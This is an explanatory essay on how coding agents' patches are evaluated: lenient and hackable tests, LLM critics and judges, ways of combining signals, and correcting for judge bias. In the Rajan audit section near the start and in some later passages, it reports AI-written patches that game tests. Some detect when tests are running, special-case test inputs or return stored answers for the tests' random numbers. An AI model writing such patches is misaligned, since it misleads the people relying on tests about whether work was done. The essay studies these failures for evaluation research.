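Rajan's audit, first published in June 2026 and since revised, looked for lenient tests. Rajan gave a model the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the correct fix for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and asked it to write patches that passed the tests without solving the issue.

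A patch that passes the tests in such an experiment may simply be correct. Rajan therefore compared the text of every passing patch with the known fix, then ran both on 6 to 12 inputs chosen by another model. A task counted as hackable if a passing patch gave a different result from the known fix on at least one input. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of the tasks were hackable. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%.

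These figures describe what the tests allow when a model is trying to cheat and can see the tests and part of the fix, which an ordinary agent can't. Without the excerpt from the fix, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%. Some of the differences may also be legitimate alternatives. If only inputs described in the issue are counted, Sonnet 5.5's rates are 21.8% with the excerpt and 10.2% without it. The sample is narrow, since all 49 tasks come from Django and Astropy, an astronomy library.

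Some of the wrong patches were blatant. One for Astropy applied its change only when it detected that the test functions were running. One for Django set the options for secure database connections only for the file names that the tests used. A critic should be able to spot patches like these, since the special cases are visible in the code.

The training data matter more for actual agents. Rajan examined the trajectories that other researchers had used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. They had kept each one because its patch passed the tests. Rajan selected one trajectory per task whose patch differed in wording from the known fix, and could compare the behavior of 873 of these patches with that of the fix.

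- 530 patches (60.7%) gave a different result on at least one input.
- 169 (19.4%) did so on an input that the issue describes.
- 60 (6.9%) were wrong fixes according to a model that reviewed those 169 cases.

The reviewing model judged 91 of the 169 differences harmless (a different order of results, for example) and 18 unclear. A second model, which did not see the first one's verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 fixes the first had called wrong and marked 32 others as wrong. The rate of wrong patches is 6.4% if both models had to call a patch wrong and 10.5% if one was enough. No person labeled any of the cases. The wrong fixes included one that skipped the exact path the tests checked and another that recognized the tests' random numbers and returned stored answers.

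The same procedure found that 5.4% of 485 patches from R2E-Gym's training trajectories were wrong fixes. In a third collection, Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces, 2.3% of 384 patches were.

The gap between 60.7% and 6.9% shows why running the code does not remove the need for judgement. Execution can establish that two patches behave differently, but not which behavior the issue calls for. In 15 of the harmless cases in the first collection, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the official fix did. Rajan's procedure therefore uses execution to find the differences and lets the model only dismiss them as harmless or unclear, so the model can't flag a patch by itself.

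### A judge's prediction against a test run

Rajan also checked a model's judgement on a question that running the tests could answer. After finding the hackable tasks, Rajan had one model write more tests to catch the wrong patches and another judge whether each test would catch them. A useful test passes on the correct fix and fails on the wrong patch, the opposite of a toxic test.

One version of the experiment first ran each new test on the correct fix, and 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result (61.9%) failed. In another version, six failing tests that the judge had endorsed were inspected, and all six had bugs, such as a wrong import path or an expectation that contradicted the function's documentation.

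Across four versions of the experiment, the judge claimed 92 times that a test would catch the wrong patch. Rajan ran the tests and could settle 61 of those claims. The judge was right about 31. Another 14 tests failed on the correct fix, and 16 passed on both patches.

Rajan summarizes the agreement between judge and execution with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

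where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the two agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Over 168 pairs of a test and a wrong patch, it was 0.41. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, that corresponds to agreement on about 70% of the pairs. The figure covers only tests that passed on the correct fix, so it leaves out the 14 claims that failed for that reason.

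Without the preliminary check, the judge's verdicts implied that seven of eight hackable tasks had been repaired, but execution confirmed only one. That is a worse result than moderate agreement might suggest.

Unlike a critic that scores patches, this judge had to predict how a short test would behave on two known versions of the code. Running the test shows this directly, so there is little reason to ask a model. Whether a patch does what an issue asks is harder to settle by execution, because someone must first decide what the right result is. One remedy for weak tests is to combine models with execution. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a model write new tests for each passing patch, keeps only those that the known fix passes, and reports that these tests refuted 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts.

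### What human reviewers reject

Human reviewers could independently check both signals, but few studies have used them. In the earlier study, 29.6% of passing patches behaved differently from the official fix, and people inspected some of these. Yao and colleagues point out that the reviewers could confirm only 28.6% of the inspected patches as incorrect and could not decide about most of the others. Even with the official fix for comparison, an issue often doesn't say enough for a reader to tell which behavior is right.

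*SWE-Bench+*, a 2024 manual inspection, had a larger effect on one agent's success rate, which fell from 12.47% to 3.97% after reviewers excluded patches that had passed only because of weak tests or leaked solutions.

More recently, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, asked project maintainers, who decide what code gets merged, to review patches written by agents. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing patches that agents wrote from mid-2024 to mid or late 2025. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four developers who maintain scikit-learn, Sphinx or pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, assessed 296 AI-written contributions. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports that the rejection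 rate for passing patches ranged from half to two thirds, depending on the model.

Maintainers also differ in their standards and sometimes reject good work. To adjust for this, the researchers slipped human-written patches into the review and used the decisions on them as a baseline. If maintainers rejected some of the human patches too, the same rejection rate for AI patches would be weak evidence about AI. The estimate of roughly half already includes this correction.

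A rejected patch may still be correct, however. daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, a summary of METR's note, lists three reasons for rejection: poor code quality, damage to other code and failure of the core function. Better tests could catch the last two. Code quality is a separate standard, since a patch can fix the bug and still be hard to read or inconsistent with the rest of the project. The share of wrong patches among those reviewed is therefore at most the half that maintainers would reject, and probably well below it.

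METR adds that the agents, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their patches after feedback. The result therefore doesn't show that the agents couldn't produce acceptable code.

Li's judges rejected a median of 10% to 22% of passing patches, far fewer than the maintainers did. The two studies used different patches and questions, so the comparison can't show which rejections were justified. But it does suggest that judges asked to decide whether a patch resolves an issue apply a lower standard than maintainers deciding whether to merge it.

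Tests of a function's output don't measure how readable its code is. A critic could judge readability, but training it to reject untidy patches that pass the tests would require labels from human reviewers rather than hidden tests.

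## When can two imperfect signals cut error?

A team that checks each patch with tests and a critic can accept the patch only if it passes both, or accept it if it passes either one. Doctors have the same choice when they combine two imperfect tests for a disease. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls the first option the AND rule, or "believe the negative", and the second the OR rule, or "believe the positive". How well each rule works depends on how often the two signals err and how often they err on the same cases.

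### The error rates of each rule

The tests accept a share *a*₁ of wrong patches and reject a share *r*₁ of right ones, and the critic's corresponding rates are *a*₂ and *r*₂. We assume for now that the two err independently, given whether a patch is right. The critic then accepts the same share of wrong patches whether they pass or fail the tests, and likewise for right patches. Their verdicts will still often agree, because both tend to accept right patches and reject wrong ones.

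If both must accept, a wrong patch gets through only when both signals err, and a right patch only when neither does:

false acceptance = *a*₁ × *a*₂

false rejection = 1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)

If one acceptance is enough, the formulas swap:

false acceptance = 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)

false rejection = *r*₁ × *r*₂

A rule that requires a patch to pass both the tests and the critic never accepts a patch that the tests alone would reject, so it can only lower false acceptance and only raise false rejection. Accepting a patch that passes either one does the reverse. Each rule trades one kind of error for the other, so total error may go up or down.

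### A worked case

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 patches, half are right. The tests accept 10% of wrong patches and reject 10% of right ones. The critic accepts 40% of wrong patches and rejects 20% of right ones, close to the median rates Li measured for GPT-6 Sol. Precision is the share of accepted patches that are right.

| Rule | Wrong patches accepted | Right patches rejected | Precision | Total error |
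|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 50 | 50 | 90.0% | 10% |
| Critic alone | 200 | 100 | 66.7% | 30% |
| Accept if both accept | 20 | 140 | 94.7% | 16% |
| Accept if either accepts | 230 | 10 | 68.1% | 24% |

Requiring a patch to pass both checks cuts false acceptance from 10% to 4% and raises precision to about 95%. But it also raises false rejection from 10% to 28% and total error from 10% to 16%. This may be a good trade for a team that is filtering training data and has more patches than it needs, but the tests alone are better for a team that wants the most correct verdicts.

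Of the 500 patches that pass the tests, the critic rejects 30 of the 50 wrong ones and 90 of the 450 right ones, so only a quarter of its rejections are correct. Each correct rejection removes an error and each mistaken one adds an error, so the total number of errors rises. It would fall only if more than half of the rejections were correct.

Whether the veto lowers the total error depends on the agent as well as the critic. If only 100 of the 1,000 patches are right, 90 of those pass the tests, along with 90 wrong ones. The same critic then vetoes 54 of the wrong patches and 18 of the right ones, and the total error falls from 10% to 6.4%. With these error rates, the veto lowers the total only when fewer than a quarter of the agent's patches are right.

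Li's data allow a rough check with real judges. When at least two of the three judges rejected a patch that had passed its tests, the fourth model agreed with them about half the time. If the fourth model was right, letting a majority of the judges veto a patch would replace wrong acceptances with about as many wrong rejections.

### When the two signals err on the same patches

*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that medical papers often assume tests are independent because this simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers seldom report how tests depend on each other. Its counterexample is a COVID-19 virus test paired with a test for antibodies, which can take weeks to appear. By then the virus test is likely to be negative. The two tests tend to miss different infected people, so requiring both to be positive would miss more people than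 the formula for independent tests predicts.

Tests and critics are likelier to have the opposite problem. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes positive dependence, in which a second test is more likely to detect the disease in people whose first test was positive. For wrong patches, the equivalent is a critic that is more likely to accept those that pass the tests. Formulas for dependent tests, such as those in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of an infection in sheep, add a covariance term to each product:

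false acceptance if both must accept = *a*₁ × *a*₂ + cov

The covariance is zero if the errors are independent and positive if they tend to fall on the same wrong patches. In the worked case, it is at most 0.06, which happens when the critic accepts every wrong patch that passes the tests. The false acceptance rate is then 0.04 + 0.06 = 10%, the same as for the tests alone.

The next table changes only how the critic treats the 50 wrong patches that pass the tests. The critic still accepts 40% of wrong patches overall, and its errors on right patches stay independent.

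| Share of wrong, passing patches that the critic accepts | False acceptance | False rejection | Precision | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 28% | 100% | 14% |
| 40% (independent errors) | 4% | 28% | 94.7% | 16% |
| 80% | 8% | 28% | 90.0% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% | 28% | 87.8% | 19% |

In the last row, the critic removes 90 right patches and no wrong ones, so precision is lower than with the tests alone. Precision stays the same when the critic accepts 80% of the wrong patches that pass the tests, because it also accepts 80% of the right ones. A critic used as a veto improves precision only if it can tell right from wrong among patches that pass the tests, and an AUC measured over all patches doesn't show whether it can.

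Even the ideal critic in the first row leaves a total error of 14%, because it removes all 50 wrong acceptances but adds 90 false vetoes.

### Why a critic inherits the tests' mistakes

Most trained critics learn from hidden-test results, which label a wrong patch YES if it passes the tests. A critic that learned these labels perfectly would always agree with the tests, so requiring both to approve a patch would change nothing. A critic that predicts the tests more accurately disagrees with them on fewer patches, so it can correct fewer of their errors.

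An imperfect critic can still help if it is right where it disagrees with its training labels. Shum and colleagues expect this because large, varied training data should average out the labels' errors. Averaging works best for mistakes scattered among similar patches. If the tests for some kind of change always miss the same fault, the critic is likely to miss it too.

The benefit also depends on which tests the critic is paired with. When a system chooses among attempts at a new issue, the only tests available are generated ones, while the critic was trained on hidden tests from other issues. The critic may therefore detect problems that the generated tests miss, which helps explain why combining the two worked so well in Jain and colleagues' experiment. Both can still make the same mistake if they reflect the same wrong interpretation of a vague issue.

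The most direct way to make the critic's errors more independent of the tests' errors is to train the critic on labels that the tests did not produce. These labels can come from maintainers' decisions, or from stronger tests that reject patches the original tests passed, so that the critic sees some of these wrong patches labeled NO. A rubric written from the issue and the code also avoids the hidden tests' labels, though a language model may misread the issue when writing a rubric, just as it may when writing a test. Using a different model for the critic helps less, since models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

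### Many attempts at one issue

Choosing among many attempts makes false acceptance more dangerous. If a rule accepts each wrong patch with probability *a*, the chance that it accepts at least one of *k* wrong patches is

1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ.

If each wrong attempt independently has a 10% chance of being accepted, the chance of accepting at least one in ten is 65%. Requiring both the tests and the critic to accept might lower the rate to 4%, which cuts that chance to 34%, but it reaches 65% again after 26 wrong attempts. If the critic accepts every wrong attempt that the tests accept, the rate stays at 10% and requiring both doesn't help.

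False rejection matters less when an issue has more correct attempts. With one, a rule that has a 28% false rejection rate has a 28% chance of rejecting it. With three, the chance of rejecting all of them is 0.28³, or about 2%.

Requiring both passing tests and the critic's approval can therefore be worse for judging single patches but better for choosing among several. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at an issue, two of them correct, and the system picks at random among the patches it accepts, or among all ten if it accepts none. With the tests alone, it picks a correct patch 75% of the time. Requiring both raises this to 82% if the tests' and critic's errors are independent, but lowers it to 68% if the critic accepts every wrong patch that passes the tests.

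These figures assume that attempts succeed or fail independently, but one agent often makes the same mistake several times. In the extreme case, all ten wrong patches share a fault, which the tests might miss on 10% of issues. The chance of accepting at least one wrong patch would then be 10% instead of 65%, but whenever the tests missed the fault, all ten would pass.

*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives a real example of requiring patches to pass both checks. An agent wrote 20 patches for each of 50 bugs found by sanitizers, tools that watch a running program for faults such as undefined behavior. Of the 1,000 patches, 504 passed tests that reproduced the bug. A language model judged the passing patches against a rubric and rejected 219 of them, or 43.5%. Some had silenced the sanitizer's error without fixing the fault,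 and others had changed production code to work around a problem in the test data.

The judge rejected nearly half of the passing patches, but because most bugs had several, the share of bugs with at least one accepted patch fell only from 96% to 80%, a loss of 8 bugs out of 48. The judge also wrongly cited compilation errors when it rejected five patches, all of which had passed the tests and so must have compiled.

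### Gates, weighted sums and tie-breaks

Systems that rank patches have more ways to use a critic than a yes or no.

| Use of the critic | When it changes the choice | Mistake it can introduce | Test mistake it can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate: drop patches with low critic scores, then rank by tests | When it drops the patch that the tests rank first | Losing a right patch | A wrong patch that the tests overrate, if the critic scores it low |
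| Weighted sum of critic score and test score | When the gap in critic scores outweighs the gap in test scores | Choosing a wrong patch over a right one that passes more tests | A small lead that a wrong patch owes to a faulty test |
| Tie-break: use the critic only when test scores are equal | When the leading patches tie | Choosing a wrong patch from the tie | None, except that it can resolve the tie |

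Jain and colleagues' rule adds the two scores but works as a gate followed by a tie-break.

A weak critic is safest as a tie-break, where it helps as long as it picks the right patch more often than chance would. However, a tie-break can't correct the result when a toxic test gives a wrong patch the lead. A gate can reject that patch, but at the risk of rejecting a right one.

A true weighted sum can make both kinds of mistake. Suppose a system averages the share of generated tests passed with the critic's score. A right patch that passes eight of ten tests and has a critic score of 0.60 gets 0.70. A wrong patch that passes five tests and has a critic score of 0.95 gets 0.725, so the system picks the wrong patch even though it fails three more tests. But the average would also let a large gap in critic scores overrule a single toxic test.

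The sum also depends on the scale of the critic's scores. Halving them would give the right patch 0.55 and the wrong one 0.49, so the right patch would win. Halving the scores would not affect a tie-break or a gate that keeps the top few patches.

When a system accepts or rejects single patches, the threshold determines whether a weighted sum acts more like a rule that requires both signals or one that accepts either. Suppose the system scores the test result as 0 or 1 and averages it with the critic's score. With a threshold of 0.75, a patch needs both a pass and a critic's score of at least 0.5. With a threshold of 0.4, a pass is enough by itself, and so is a critic's score of at least 0.8.

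Masud and colleagues advise against training rewards that sum signals in a way that lets a high score from a learned or similarity-based signal make up for failed tests. Fixed weighted sums were common in the work they surveyed, and they call this design fragile because a fine-grained signal can outweigh a sparse pass-or-fail result. They recommend gating or filtering instead, as in Posterior-GRPO, a training method that rewards a model's reasoning only after its code has passed the tests.

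The tests can also check the critic's objections, as in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026). A judge that rejects a program proposes a fix, and the system runs the original and the fixed version on the existing tests and on extra inputs that respect the specification. If both versions pass and give the same outputs, the fix was unnecessary, and the system accepts the program. If both fail the extra tests, the system uses only the existing ones and may ask the judge again, showing it the failed tests. If the case is still unresolved after a set number of rounds, the rejection stands.

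This filter targets the critic's vetoes of right patches, which raised the error rate so much in the worked case when both signals had to approve. If it reversed all 90 of those vetoes and let through no wrong patches, the total error would fall from 16% to 7%, below the tests' 10%. A real filter would do less well, because its inputs may not reveal the difference that a necessary fix makes, and the system would then accept a wrong patch.

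### Adding more judges

Another way to combine signals is to add more critics and let them vote. If their errors were independent, a large panel of judges that were each right more often than not would almost always be right. Their errors are not independent. By a standard formula, *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ carry as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, ten judges count as about 3.6, and no number of judges can count as more than five.

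*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges comparing pairs of texts provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. Mixing model families, prompts or training runs did not remove their shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that judges beyond the fifth added almost nothing. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), no jury that took the median score clearly beat the best single judge on any of seven sets of judgments. None of these studies tested judges on patches, so the exact figures may not apply to code.

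Li tried combining three judges on code, comparing the improvement according to the judges with the improvement according to the tests for 20 pairs of agent versions. The average gap for a single judge was 3.8 points, ranging from 2.9 for GPT-5 mini to 5.1 for GPT-6 Sol. A majority vote widened the gap to 4.3 points. Averaging the judges' stated probabilities narrowed it to 3.0, about as good as the best judge alone.

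The errors still depended on the agent under both methods. Li detected a difference in how the majority vote treated the two versions in 11 of the 20 pairs, compared with 9 to 12 pairs for the single judges.

Voting can also increase false acceptance. It helps only when each judge is usually right about the kind of patch being judged. Li's judges had median false acceptance rates of 66%, 66% and 40%. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would accept about 62% of failed patches, more than the judges' average of 57%.

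Combining worked better on Li's other task, judging conversations between customer-service agents and users. Three of the four judges favored one agent and the fourth, GPT-6 Sol, favored the other, so their errors partly cancelled. By the task's own measure of success, GPT-4o was 9.0 points worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at handling retail customers, but GPT-6 Sol rated it 17.8 points better. When acceptance required at least three of the four judges, their combined verdicts differed from the task's own measure by only 0.5 points for retail customers and 2.7 for airline customers. Also accepting two-to-two splits exaggerated the difference between the agents on retail customers by 8.3 points.

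## Does a critic stay accurate when the agent changes?

The formulas for combining tests with a critic treat the critic's error rates as fixed. But teams keep replacing their coding agents, so a critic trained on one agent's attempts soon has to judge another's. A team may also keep relying on a judge's error rates after replacing the agent they were measured on.

### Learning from another agent's attempts

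In 2024, Pan and colleagues trained critics on attempts from different sources. Their usual critic was trained on a mixture of attempts by commercial models and by their own agent. When it chose among eight attempts, the agent's success rate rose from 20.6% to about 27%. With a critic trained only on the commercial models' attempts, the success rate leveled off early, at around 22%. Training only on the agent's own attempts brought a moderate gain, smaller than the mixture's.

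The mixture was also larger, so some of the five-point gap may come from the amount of data. If Pan and colleagues matched successes with failures as in their main recipe, the critic that stalled had 886 training examples and the critic trained on the mixture had 2,636.

Shum and colleagues made a similar comparison a year later with two stronger agents, Flash and Max. They trained one critic on attempts by the agent it would judge, one on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4, and one on a mixture. Each critic then chose among 32 attempts per task.

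| Source of training attempts | Flash: AUC | Flash: calibration error | Flash: tasks solved (%) | Max: AUC | Max: calibration error | Max: tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 0.785 | 0.148 | 58.6 | 0.727 | 0.067 | 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.778 | 0.113 | 58.2 | 0.728 | 0.145 | 70.6 |
| Mixture | 0.804 | 0.033 | 59.6 | 0.751 | 0.082 | 70.2 |

The source of the critic's training attempts hardly mattered for choosing an attempt. The largest difference was 1.4 points, or seven tasks, and the mixture came last for Max. The mixture had the best AUC for both agents, by about 0.02. Training on the agent's own attempts gave the worst calibrated critic for Flash but the best calibrated one for Max, so calibration followed no clear pattern.

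So the large penalty from 2024 did not recur, possibly because the earlier agent failed in ways the commercial models seldom did. Even after fine-tuning, it repeated the same action three times in a row on 23.8% of the benchmark's tasks, and a critic trained on few such attempts might have judged them poorly.

Shum and colleagues also tested already trained critics on Flash, Max and OpenHands-LM-32B. OpenHands-LM-32B was the weakest agent, judging by how few tasks were solved when critics picked from its attempts. The SWE-Gym critic's calibration error was 0.164 for OpenHands-LM-32B, 0.223 for Flash and 0.283 for Max. Its AUC did not decline in the same way (0.718, 0.776 and 0.752), so it ranked the stronger agents' attempts about as well even though its scores were further from the real success rates. Part of the increase in calibration error may come from the critic's short input limit,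 since the stronger agents produced many trajectories too long for it. SWE-RM's calibration error was 0.051 for Flash and 0.047 for Max, which had supplied some of its training data, and 0.080 for OpenHands-LM-32B, which had not.

A critic built for one agent can still be the better choice for another, as DeepSWE's critic was for the R2E-Gym agent in LatentSift's comparison. But this was a small change, since both agents run in the same framework and use the same editing interface. The results for Meta's CWM don't show whether critics transfer between agents, because CWM has no published critic and Han and colleagues retrained all four critics for it.

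### Judges and the failures of stronger agents

Prompted judges aren't trained on any particular agent's attempts, but their errors also depend on whose patch they are judging. Li's 35 submissions, all made with mini-SWE-agent, solved between 20.0% and 77.6% of the issues. GPT-6 Sol accepted between 2% and 69% of the failed patches, depending on the submission. The range was 7.5% to 95% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 9.5% to 90% for GPT-5 mini.

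These raw rates depend on both how the judge treats an agent's patches and which issues the agent fails, and a strong agent fails fewer and different issues than a weak one. Li therefore compared agents within each issue. Suppose six agents fail the same issue, and a judge accepts agent A's patch and two of the other five. On this issue, the judge accepts A's failures 60 points more often than the others' (100% against 40%). Averaging this difference over all the issues A failed shows how lenient the judge is towards A's failures compared with other agents'. The same calculation on passing patches shows how readily the judge recognizes A's successes. Subtracting the first average from the second gives A's relative discrimination, which measures how well the judge separates A's right patches from its wrong ones compared with other agents'.

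Li then correlated both measures with the agents' solve rates. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the agents in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The last two columns come from a follow-up with eight submissions made with OpenHands.

| Judge | mini-SWE-agent: leniency to failures | mini-SWE-agent: discrimination | OpenHands: leniency to failures | OpenHands: discrimination |
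|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.827 | −0.783 | 0.905 | −0.976 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.764 | −0.718 | 0.976 | −0.952 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.865 | −0.741 | 0.952 | −0.881 |
| Average | 0.819 | −0.747 | 0.944 | −0.937 |

Judges accepted failed patches more often from the stronger half of the 35 submissions than from the weaker half, by 21 to 26 points when measured relative to other agents on the same issues. They also accepted more of the stronger agents' correct patches, but that increase was smaller, so they were worse at telling the stronger agents' correct patches from their failed ones.

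This makes a critic's veto less useful as agents improve. In the earlier worked case, the critic accepted 40% of wrong patches, and its veto lowered the total error only when fewer than a quarter of the agent's patches were right. If the critic accepts 69% of wrong patches, the top of GPT-6 Sol's range, and nothing else changes, that limit falls to about 15%. The agents whose failures GPT-6 Sol accepts that often tend to be strong, solving far more than 15% of their issues.

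The OpenHands follow-up is only partly independent of the original study. Li fixed its plan before reading the new verdicts but after seeing the original result, and used the same 250 issues and judges. The follow-up shows that the pattern isn't limited to mini-SWE-agent, but not that it holds for other bugs. Within those limits, the evidence is strong. Only 4 of the 40,320 possible orderings of eight agents would give a correlation with leniency at least as extreme, and the average stays above 0.91 when any one submission is left out.

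### Is the agent's strength the cause?

Agent strength was not randomly assigned, and the submissions differ in model, release date, reasoning effort and program version. The OpenHands submissions also differ in computing budget. Newer models might write code in a style that judges like, whether or not it works better. The correlation therefore does not establish causation, and Li tested several ways it could have arisen without the judges treating stronger agents differently.

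The 0.819 correlation with leniency might have arisen because agents failed on different issues, even though the comparison was within issues. To check, Li randomly shuffled each judge's verdicts among the agents that had the same test result on the same issue. This keeps hard issues hard to judge but removes any link between a verdict and the agent. In 200 shuffles, the average correlation was −0.001, and none came close to 0.819.

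Empty patches could also have produced this pattern, since every judge rejects them and weak agents may submit more of them. With empty patches excluded, the correlations were only a little weaker, at 0.777 for leniency and −0.694 for discrimination.

Errors in the tests are harder to rule out. If the tests wrongly reject more of the stronger agents' patches, the judges are right to accept those patches and only appear lenient. Li used GPT-5.5 to referee the failed patches that most judges had accepted. Its verdicts disagreed with the tests about equally often for strong and weak agents (the correlation with solve rate was −0.003). Adjusting the judges' false acceptance rates for these verdicts barely changed how strongly those rates correlated with solve rate. The largest change was for GPT-5 mini, from 0.848 to 0.814. However, GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges.

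Li first saw the pattern in AgentRewardBench, where human experts, rather than tests, judged 1,106 attempts by four web-browsing agents. All 15 automatic evaluators accepted failures by the strongest agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, by 5.0 points on average. All 15 accepted failures by the weakest, Llama 3.3, less often, by 6.7 points on average. With only four agents, this could be chance (p = 0.17), but it makes it less likely that faulty software tests created the whole pattern.

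The same data gave mixed evidence on whether judges favor their own model family. A Claude judge accepted Claude's failures 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures, but a Llama judge accepted Llama's failures 7.9 points less often.

The agent's account of its work doesn't explain the pattern either, because the judges read only the issue and the patch. The simplest remaining explanation is that a strong agent's wrong patch is usually closer to correct than a weaker agent's. It edits the correct function and handles the case in the issue, but fails on something a reader has to infer. This is plausible, but Li did not measure how close each failed patch was to being correct.

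### Judging an upgrade

Rising leniency distorts the decision a team makes most often, which is whether a new version of its agent is better than the old one. In Li's comparison of 20 pairs of versions, the judges overstated the change by 2.8 points on average. In one pair, the new version used a newer mini-SWE-agent and a higher reasoning setting for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The solve rate changed by −0.4 points according to the tests (95% interval −5.2 to +4.4), but rose by 8.0 points according to GPT-5 mini and 9.6 according to GPT-6 Sol. Both judges' intervals excluded zero.

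Across the 60 judge-pair combinations, the judges found eight improvements that the tests could not establish and missed three that the tests did establish. No judge confidently favored the agent that the tests showed to be worse. The judges ranked the 35 submissions broadly as the tests did, because most of those agents differ much more in performance than two successive versions of an agent do.

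### Why an old correction can make things worse

A team that knows its judge's error rates might try to correct for them. Suppose a share *p* of an agent's patches is right. The judge accepts a share *a* of the right patches and a share *f* of the wrong ones. Overall it accepts

*q* = *a* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*) = *f* + (*a* − *f*) × *p*,

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*a* − *f*).

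Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on screening for disease. The divisor *a* − *f* is the judge's true acceptance rate minus its false acceptance rate, which measures how well it separates correct patches from incorrect ones. The formula is exact if *a* and *f* are the right rates for the agent being judged, so reusing rates measured on the old agent's labeled patches can bias the estimate for the new one.

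In an invented example, the old and new agents each write 100 patches. The judge accepts 90% of the correct patches from both, but it accepts 60% of the old agent's incorrect patches and 70% of the new agent's.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Right patches | 50 | 60 |
| Right patches accepted | 45 | 54 |
| Wrong patches accepted | 30 | 28 |
| All patches accepted | 75 | 82 |
| Estimate of right patches, using the old agent's rates | 50 | 73 |

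The true gain is 10 points, but the judge's raw verdicts show a gain of only 7. Applying the correction to the new agent gives (0.82 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.73, a gain of 23 points. If false acceptance had stayed at 60%, the judge would have accepted 78 of the new agent's patches, and the correction would have given the true rate of 60%.

To see where the error comes from, write *a*′, *f*′ and *p*′ for the new agent's values. Putting its true acceptance share into the old formula and subtracting *p*′ leaves

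error = [(*a*′ − *a*) × *p*′ + (*f*′ − *f*) × (1 − *p*′)] / (*a* − *f*).

The numerator is the change in the judge's error rates, weighted by the shares of right and wrong patches the new agent writes. In the example it is 0.10 × 0.40, or 4 points. Dividing by the old discrimination of 0.30 gives about 13 points.

The raw comparison did better because two errors partly cancelled. A judge with a discrimination of 0.30 shrinks a true gain of 10 points to 3, and its growing leniency added 4 points. The correction removes the shrinkage but magnifies the error from leniency. If two versions are equally good, there is no shrinkage to remove, so the correction can only enlarge the error.

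In Li's data, correcting the new version's score with the old version's rates raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. The correction divides by the judge's discrimination. The judges' median discrimination was between 0.19 and 0.38, so the correction typically multiplied errors by about 2.6 to 5.3. In 35% of cases the corrected solve rate fell below 0% or above 100%, and Li had to set it to 0% or 100%.

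Dividing by a small number also magnifies ordinary sampling noise, so the correction can increase error even if the judge's error rates never change. When Li simulated judges with constant error rates, the correction multiplied their average error by about 1.5 to 1.7, compared with 5.2 for the real judges. The increase varies by judge. In Claude Opus 5.5's partial results, the error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

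Re-scoring a fixed set of old labeled patches can't show how a judge treats a new agent's mistakes, because the set contains nothing that agent wrote. Some teams re-score such a set to notice when a provider has changed the model behind a judge. Li did this with 100 patches, and 86% to 91% of the new verdicts matched the old ones.

### Labeling a sample of current patches

What does work is to label some of the new agent's own output. Li recommends drawing issues at random, establishing whether each version's patch is right, by tests or expert review, and combining those labels with the judge's verdicts on all the issues:

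estimated gain = λ × (judge's gain on all issues) + (labeled gain − λ × judge's gain on the labeled issues).

Suppose the judge's scores show a gain of 7 points over all 250 issues. On the 80 labeled issues, the judge's scores show a gain of 8 and the labels show 10. With λ = 1, the estimate is 7 + (10 − 8) = 9 points. The labeled issues measure the judge's error on these two versions, so the method does not have to assume that its errors have stayed the same. Because the labeled issues are a random sample, any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate. The tuned version chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the labels.

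Li simulated such audits on the 20 version pairs. With 80 labeled issues, a 95% interval based on the labels alone was 14.9 points wide on average and contained the true difference 94.3% of the time. Adding the judge with λ = 1 increased the average width to 19.8 points. Tuning λ reduced it to 14.2 points, about 5% narrower than with labels alone. Intervals based only on the judge's verdicts contained the true difference just 80% of the time.

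The judge saves so little because two versions of an agent mostly solve the same issues. Only issues that just one version solves show which is better, and on those the judge's verdicts carry little information. The median correlation between the judged and the tested difference on an issue was 0.21. Labeling mainly the issues where the judge's two verdicts differ didn't help either, at 15.0 points.

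Re-estimating the judge's discrimination from the labels and dividing by it is also a poor substitute. In the web-agent data, the resulting estimate stayed about 6 points off however many tasks Li labeled, while the tuned combination was 1.8 points off with 160 labeled tasks.

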